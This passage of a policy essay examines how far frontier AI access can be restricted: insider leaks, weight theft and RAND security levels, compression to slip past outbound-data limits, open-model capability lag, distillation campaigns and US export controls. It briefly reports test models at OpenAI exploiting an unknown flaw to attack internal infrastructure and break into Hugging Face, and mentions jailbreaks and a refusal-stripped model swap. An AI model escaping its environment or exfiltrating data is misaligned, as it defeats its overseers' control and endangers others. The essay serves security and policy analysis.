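Logging could catch that insider, since a contractor hired to rate answers has no reason to use Mythos for anything else. But confidentiality is again a problem, because a store of security teams' requests would itself be valuable to an attacker. When Anthropic began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, it conceded that the change "carries real costs for us with customers". In September it introduced a system for businesses that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise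 Safeguards*). This could make monitoring acceptable to more defenders, but investigators would presumably have fewer records to check when a tip arrives weeks late, as it did in April.

A developer that hands out weights can put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy. The marks barely affect honest users and may deter an employee who is afraid of losing their job. They work less well against someone who can remove the mark or who doesn't fear being caught.

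### A handful of users or everyone

Defenders of limited release can reply that letting in a few extra people is very different from publishing a model, and for hosted models this is mostly right. The forum group was tiny, and without the weights it could not retrain the model or give it to the public. It also had to send every request through systems where Anthropic might see it. SiliconANGLE notes that the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. If so, the possibility of being monitored limited what these users did, even while Anthropic failed to notice them.

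In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The report's cases of misuse, from December 2025 to August 2026, all involved other Claude models. This offers some further reassurance, but the finding is weaker evidence because Anthropic did not discover the April access by itself.

But the number of intruders is a poor measure of the danger. Judging by Mozilla's experience with Firefox, a few skilled attackers with several weeks of access could find many serious flaws, and they would still know about them after their account was closed. Because access had been so easy, Lindner guessed that China must already have it if a random forum did.

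A later report about China is also weakly supported. In June, the news site Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the US government suspected a China-linked group of using a jailbreak of Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, adds that the government's evidence was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. Even if the suspicion was correct, a jailbreak is a different failure from giving access to someone who should not have it.

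The reply is much weaker for weights, because anyone who gets a leaked copy can publish it within hours. Miqu was apparently leaked by a single employee of one customer. A spy or criminal who steals weights might keep them secret to preserve the advantage, but an enthusiast has good reason to share them. If someone had posted the weights of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the defenders' head start would have ended on the day it was announced.

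## Can model weights be protected from theft?

Even if a developer shares its model with nobody, a hacker, a foreign intelligence service or an employee may copy the weights from the developer's own servers. Stricter rules about who can use the model do little to prevent this kind of theft.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is the standard work on the subject. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights of such a model avoids that cost. To run it, they need only computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into. The architecture is even harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it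 and an engineer can memorise it. A thief might also be able to infer it from the weights.

The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the safeguards, as people already do with open-weight models.

Removing a model's refusals may barely reduce its capabilities. In November 2026, an intruder at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open-weight models, replaced its copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with one altered to stop refusing requests. Customers unknowingly used the altered model for 53 hours. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that refusals fell to zero while scores on two capability tests stayed the same. The intruder used weights that were already public, but a thief could alter stolen weights in the same way.

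If the thief keeps the copy secret, as an intelligence service probably would, the restriction still keeps the model from ordinary criminals.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

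| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
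| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A company can encrypt its main copy perfectly and still lose the weights through a less secure copy on another server. Some attacks are also cheaper than many security experts realise. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

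At SL3 and above, the defender must assume that an attacker may already have inside access or know of a software flaw that nobody else has found. RAND therefore recommends reducing the number of people who can access the weights and giving everyone else an interface that lets them use the model without copying it.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It called for new AI hardware that would let a model answer requests while its weights stayed locked inside. It also did not believe that existing products and standard practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is a serious problem for hosted models, which must be connected to a network for customers to use them. At SL5, a developer would keep all copies of the weights offline except those serving customers.

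The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, a limit others thought unnecessary or unworkable. The levels are best read as a rough scale based on expert opinion, since nobody has measured how often a system at each level resists a real attack.

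### How close developers have come

Developers say little in public about how well they protect their weights, partly because the details would help attackers. In an undated talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on some of SL4. Thiergart stressed that no company had said so publicly. If the estimate is right and still holds, leading developers can stop most opportunistic hackers but cannot count on stopping a dishonest employee, let alone an intelligence agency.

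In their safety frameworks, AI companies promise stronger security as their models improve. The newsletter ailabwatch compared the frameworks of three companies. Google DeepMind recommended protection ranging from roughly SL2 to SL4, with the highest level for AI that could do AI research almost without people. Anthropic said it had implemented a standard that protected against most attackers. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, nor about ten other groups with similar resources. A later standard was supposed to stop states too, but Anthropic had not yet specified it. OpenAI had a "High" security standard and planned to define a "Critical" one.

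ailabwatch considered these plans inadequate. It found OpenAI's standard so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company met it, and noted that OpenAI did not say which attackers it was meant to stop. Google DeepMind described its levels only as recommendations. All three companies also left themselves room to do less if a competitor went ahead without similar protection.

The strongest criticism is that Anthropic's standard did not cover employees who could request access to systems that process the weights. ailabwatch argued that this probably exempted a lot of people, and that a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because a hacker can take over an employee's account. This argument is convincing, and RAND makes the related point that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as employees or break into their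 devices. The newsletter also suggested that Anthropic added the exception because it could not meet its earlier standard, but this is a guess about motive. The comparison is undated, and companies often revise these frameworks, so some of the wording may have changed.

Anthropic has since cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights, as RAND would recommend. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing exploited a previously unknown software flaw inside the company and attacked its research infrastructure before breaking into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. A human intruder who found the same flaw could presumably have used it too. OpenAI's plans include tighter network access, better monitoring and regular automated security tests.

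### The record of known breaches

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. LLaMA and Miqu leaked through people who had received the files with the developers' permission.

The closest case since then happened at Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Later that month, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted its research machines and used that access to reach Fireworks' development systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the loss as billing information, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks' notice also mentioned "incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to *Fireworks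 AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Chinese report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes these as unfinished model weights.

Intruders seem to have reached some private weights, but there is no sign that any belonged to a frontier developer. The attackers probably weren't after weights. Fireworks blamed a criminal group that sells stolen access to hosted models, a practice called LLMjacking, which leaves the victim paying for the computing. Greig cites Google researchers who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A criminal who only wants to use or resell a model may well prefer a stolen password to a terabyte of weights that needs expensive hardware to run.

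In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the breach more than a year later, when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

The second incident led to a criminal charge in October 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone had put it there. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid it to capture confidential conversations. According to the complaint, cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to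 attend meetings there. The allegation has not been proven, and the charge concerns intercepted speech, not stolen weights. But recordings of such meetings could reveal research methods and plans, and some attacks that rely on physical access to a building bypass the network entirely.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and posted it online, because people would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Advanced intruders often stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. A company that discovers a theft may also keep it quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation.

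Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model. If 80% of such thefts soon became public, hearing of none would lower that estimate to about 8%. If only 10% became public, the estimate would fall only to about 28%. The starting figure is arbitrary, but a person who believes RAND's experts should learn very little from the absence of reported thefts.

### Limits on outgoing data

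Model weights are much larger than secrets such as passwords, which helps defenders. A frontier model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however clever the attack. The limit therefore works even if the defender doesn't know how the thief got in.

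The limit works less well if a thief can shrink the file first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that thieves could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to be fast enough for everyday use. A thief can accept a damaged copy and later repair much of it with more training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

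The figures in the table are for a 1-terabyte model and a thief who can use the whole outgoing allowance. The defender's chance of noticing the transfer before it is complete is 1 − (1 − p)^T, where T is the number of days the transfer takes and p is the chance of noticing it on any given day, here 1%.

| Compression | Time at 10 GB a day | Chance of noticing in time | Time at 1 GB a day | Chance of noticing in time |
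|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 63% | 1,000 days | Over 99.9% |
| 16 times | About 6 days | 6% | About 62 days | 47% |
| 100 times | 1 day | 1% | 10 days | 10% |

Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 thus turns a transfer the defender will probably notice into one it will probably miss. Making the limit ten times stricter offsets much of this effect. Brown and colleagues use the same kind of model and acknowledge that it doesn't account for how a more active thief might be easier to spot. In practice, ordinary traffic would also use most of the allowance, slowing the thief down.

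The evidence for the compression figures is uneven. The researchers measured the 16-fold result on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, whose score on a broad multiple-choice test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they compressed a model with 7 billion weights about tenfold, its score on the same test fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, where random guessing would score about 25%. But they gave the larger model far less repair training, which may explain part of the loss.

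The 100-fold figure rests on measurements of how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals. These suggested that larger models might be easier to compress, but the researchers did not run full evaluations to see how well the compressed model still worked. It would be sensible for a developer to plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as a real possibility.

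Whether a strict limit is practical depends on what the model produces. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A million users would then receive 30 gigabytes a day, three times the larger limit in the table. If each also received one 1.5-megabyte image a day, the total would rise to about 1.5 terabytes, and a developer could hardly detect a slow theft by volume alone.

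Developers can reduce this conflict in several ways. Text compresses well and weights generally do not, so a developer can compress the model's answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. The paper on text compression also suggests that the most capable model could answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply for the user. Brown and colleagues propose keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that generate images and speech, so that only a small amount of text has to leave the most sensitive machines.

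The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. The figures above suggest that both can be right, depending on whether the service sends mostly text or a lot of video. Output limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. They also don't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies accused Chinese companies of using distillation.

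Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that change the weights themselves:

- They trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%, which would turn a transfer of six days into one of less than seven.
- They examined a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. They found that an attacker could undo this for a single layer at little cost, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.
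- They hid a watermark in the weights that recorded where and when a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived ordinary further training.

The researchers preferred the watermark because it is cheap and effective. A developer could use it to identify which server the weights were stolen from and to help prove that a model found elsewhere was stolen. But the researchers did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it, and it can help only after the theft. Even then, a state that uses the model in secret may never give anyone a copy to inspect.

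### The cost of strong security and the case for government help

Researchers work fastest when they can open a model, change it and copy it to another machine without asking anyone, and strong security takes away much of that freedom. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. SL5 would require companies to change how they build data centres, and some of the work could take years. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow researchers most.

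A company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind competitors that don't. According to ailabwatch, this is why developers are not planning for SL5, and they will need to coordinate. It recommends that each company state what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, so that outsiders can compare this with the company's actual security. It also warns that companies cannot wait for a dangerous model before they start building SL5, because completing it in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. It suggests preparing now so that companies can strengthen protection quickly later.

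Governments have good reason to get involved, because the company pays for security but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Even a well-run company therefore has reason to spend too little. A government could set a minimum standard for every leading developer in its country, which would remove part of the competitive penalty for spending more on security, though the standard wouldn't cover foreign developers. The government could also share what its intelligence agencies know about attacks that never became public. RAND thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, which already has experience vetting staff and running isolated networks.

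Governments are also vulnerable to theft. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Close government involvement would also give officials more influence over who uses the best models, and perhaps direct access to them. A sensible arrangement would let agencies test a developer's defences and warn it about attacks without giving them their own copy of the weights, since each extra copy would also need protecting.

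For now, solid SL3 security is the more achievable goal, and it would stop many of the criminals and insiders most likely to sell or publish a model. Protection against leading states takes longer to build than most models stay at the frontier, so a developer that wants this protection has to start before knowing which model will need it.

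## How soon do others reach the same capability?

Even a developer that prevents every leak and theft cannot keep a capability to itself for long, because others can build it too. Students, for example, rebuilt GPT-2 within months of its announcement. The most important factor for a sharing restriction is the capability lag, the time between the first closed model at a given level of ability and the first open-weight model at that level. Once the open-weight model is released, anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

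### Catching up without the weights

The obvious way to match a restricted model is to train another one. Competitors learn from an announcement that a capability is possible and worth paying for. The blogger scaling01 (2026) suggests in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that catching up may be easier than leading, because the leaders have already shown which direction to take. Methods also spread as researchers publish papers and change employers.

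The amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level also keeps falling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train the original GPT-4, which scores 126 on Epoch's index of general ability. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, a little over a quarter as many.

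Another closed developer came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. GPT-5.5 undermined Anthropic's restriction less than a model with published weights would have, because OpenAI could still monitor its users and refuse their requests.

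### Reading a lag off an index

Measuring a lag requires putting models that took different tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by giving each model an ability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. In the usual form of this kind of statistical model, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d))). A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the known scores, so no model has to take every test.

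The best closed score and the best open-weight score, plotted over time, form two lines. The vertical distance between them is the gap in ability, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months.

Even with exact scores, the measured lag depends on which closed model the count starts from. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than eight months behind if the count starts from GPT-5, which it beat, but five months behind if it starts from Gemini 3 Pro, which still scored higher.

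In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by measuring the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open model matching it. Averaged over the levels both had reached, the lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as around three, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted an open model as having caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. The lag varied a lot, and for a while in 2024 there was none, because Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

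Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark results many times and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag under this lenient test was four months. Requiring the open model to score higher outright raised the lag to six months.

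The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the two estimates come from different methods and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

### Kimi K3 and the models outsiders cannot test

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the company's own comparison on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three closed models were less than two months old, so Kimi K3 seemed to have almost caught up with them.

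scaling01 was rightly sceptical. None of the 35 benchmarks tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and most of them tested vision or work as an agent. Other measures gave quite different lags, as the table shows. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

| What scaling01 estimated in July 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 behind closed US models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
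| The same, using preliminary ECI scores | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| The same, using long-term ECI trends | About 6 months |
| Time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview after its announcement, ECI trends | About 11 months (range 8.7 to 14.4) |

The last figure is so much larger because it is a forecast rather than a backward-looking lag. A backward-looking lag measures how long ago closed models were as capable as the open model is now, regardless of how far they have advanced since. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag would have been the same even if Anthropic had had a model far better than Mythos Preview in July. Someone who restricts a model needs a forecast because they want to know how long others will take to match it. scaling01's forecast assumes that past trends continue and that Mythos Preview would score about 161, a figure converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

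Epoch AI gives two reasons why its lags may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public test results, and leading companies don't always release their best models. Some Anthropic employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from then would add six weeks to the lag of any model that eventually matches it.

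The frontier has also moved quickly since July. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5, and scaling01 estimated that Moonshot AI and Z.ai were gaining about 14 to 16 points a year. If the best open models improved at that pace from Kimi K3's score, they would reach 174 roughly 10 to 12 months after Fable 5.2 did. This is only an extrapolation, and the lag will be shorter if open developers are speeding up as well.

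Kimi K3 is also hard to run, and few people have the hardware for it at home. At one byte per weight it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. Compressing it to half a byte per weight reduces this to 10 chips, or 44 high-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, not counting the extra memory the model needs while it runs.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. Small models reach the same capability later than large open ones, so people who have only their own computer wait longer than people who can pay for a server. This difference matters less when hosting companies let anyone rent a large open model by the request.

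### Hacking and GLM-5.3

The lag in the field that a restriction is supposed to protect can differ from the lag on a general index. AISI tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On longer attacks through simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models were much cheaper to run.

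That June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued, prematurely, that such abilities could no longer be kept from attackers because open models had closed the gap. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

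Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, made Uren's argument much stronger. According to Axios, Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests no lag on that skill. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, so closed models still seemed to be ahead there.

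Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI had found for general ability, but a single model can't show whether hacking ability always takes longer to copy.

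In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) thought that GLM-5.3 had already ended the defenders' head start. They concluded that the model, like Mythos Preview, had a strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. Z.ai published its weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Using simple techniques, the researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

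Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when an unguarded open model looks dangerous. Still, its account is compatible with a lag of six to seven months on the index. An open model becomes dangerous once it can carry out the attack, which may happen well before it matches the best closed model overall.

### Six Firefox releases for $1,000 each

Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix before the updated program reaches users, and the time in between is called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and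 the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would have to repeat some of that work, though probably only once. Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, which failed. It warns that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed, and mentions Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI planned to publish in early November.

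The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked any of the work. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

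Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could do similar work. From 18 Firefox patches it built eight working attacks, and from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built another eight. These success rates are not comparable with Epoch AI's six out of six, because a Firefox release can contain many fixes and an attacker needs only one that yields a working attack. At first, attacks of this quality required access to a leading closed model with its safeguards off, but by October anyone with some skill and a modest budget could build them with a public model.

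This affects how much a head start helps. When Mozilla published its fixes in the spring, few people had a model that could turn them into attacks before users received the update. A project that publishes the same kind of fix now gives attackers a useful clue. Repairing software while the strongest models are still restricted is therefore better than repairing it later, even if defenders would eventually find the same flaws. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing updates faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but the experiment produced attacks in less than two days.

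### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can also learn from a stronger model by distillation, which means sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. They can also have it grade their own model's work. Companies regularly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

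Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories reached it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
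|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and ways to answer politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot one account at a time. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and near-identical prompts. It says it identified the laboratories with high confidence, partly from technical data about the requests, but outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

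The US government made a similar accusation in September. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports on an advisory in which the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from US models on an industrial scale, potentially with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory officially supports Anthropic's account, but the accusation doesn't establish how much the copying helped.

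The main disagreement is over how much Chinese laboratories' progress depends on distillation. Anthropic thinks their rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doesn't think distillation is the main driver. Anthropic has an interest in the question, since it supports strict controls on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

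A rough calculation gives some support to Lambert's side. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of a training run of 20 trillion. DeepSeek had only about 1% of the exchanges, which seems far too little to explain most of its progress. However, volume can understate the value of this material, because developers would use it late in training, when they teach a model to reason or use tools and good examples are scarce.

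scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the rate of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since around August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. This is what one would expect if they had started copying on a large scale, but scaling01 did not consider it a particularly good estimate. Following may be easier than leading, the laboratories may train for well-known benchmarks, and anyone who looks only at the two fastest-growing companies will see fast growth. Distillation probably shortens the lag somewhat, but nobody has shown by how much.

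Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is some evidence that a competitor can get close to Mythos Preview without distilling it on a large scale. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so Z.ai could hardly have collected millions of its answers. Z.ai could have used answers from weaker public models, but its own training on hacking tasks presumably mattered a lot. A public hosted service exposes a model to large-scale distillation from the first day. A limited release protects against that, but it doesn't stop a competitor from training its own model.

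### How long a restriction can matter

Recent experience suggests that restricting one developer's model can keep hacking capabilities from the public for about five to seven months, which could be enough time for fast defenders to repair most of the flaws they know about. Planning on an average would be unwise, though, because the lag disappeared for a time in 2024. Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would catch up within 6 to 12 months may still prove right, but attackers need only one company to catch up, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 before the end of August.

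The lag could grow if closed developers speed up or if China restricts exports of its own models. It could shrink if a well-funded company decides to publish a frontier model, which can happen without warning.

The time defenders need varies more between fields than the lag does. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind in both biology and hacking. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test of visual reasoning. But a lag of a few months helps much less in biology than in software, because biological defences take years to build. Even within computer security, some defenders need longer than others. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told The Next Web that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

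A restriction should also last longer against harms that take a lot of computing. Running GLM-5.3 cost $1,000 per Firefox version, which almost any attacker could pay. An operation that needs thousands of copies of a very large model working for weeks is harder to mount, because it requires many chips as well as the downloaded weights. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A criminal group has far less than either country. If it rented more, the companies providing it could notice, though none did in the Firefox experiment.

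All of this favours restrictions that expire separately for each model. Once an open model has the capabilities that led to Mythos Preview being restricted, withholding Mythos Preview keeps a good tool from defenders while doing little to hinder attackers. The same developer may still have good reason to hold back its newest model, because others have had little time to catch up with it.

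## Can the law control access precisely?

A restriction that expires separately for each model needs rules that can single out one model and the people who should not use it. Since January 2025 the US government has tried a rule on weights, an order against two named models and a testing scheme that it calls voluntary. Export controls look suited to this because an ordinary export licence already depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it, but they fit much less well when people use a model over the internet and nothing is shipped.

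### Closed weights on the control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main US system of export controls. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a new category, 4E091, to control the weights of certain advanced closed AI models, including some produced outside the United States.

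A control like this affects a developer that wants to copy a model's weights to a foreign data centre or give them to a foreign partner. It does not affect a customer in Paris who sends requests to a model in Virginia, because the weights stay in Virginia.

BIS left published weights out because it judged that the economic and social benefits of letting people publish them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The word "currently" left BIS room to change its mind. There was also a constitutional difficulty. Gomes notes that US courts treat computer code as expression, so a rule requiring permission to publish it would have to pass the most demanding test courts apply. It is less clear whether the same protection covers model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating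 AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so the control on weights was never tested in practice. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) still described 4E091 as a category that BIS was not enforcing.

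### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to only a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The US government had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations count a person as foreign unless they are a US citizen or lawful resident. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that keeping them away from the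 models might exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem.

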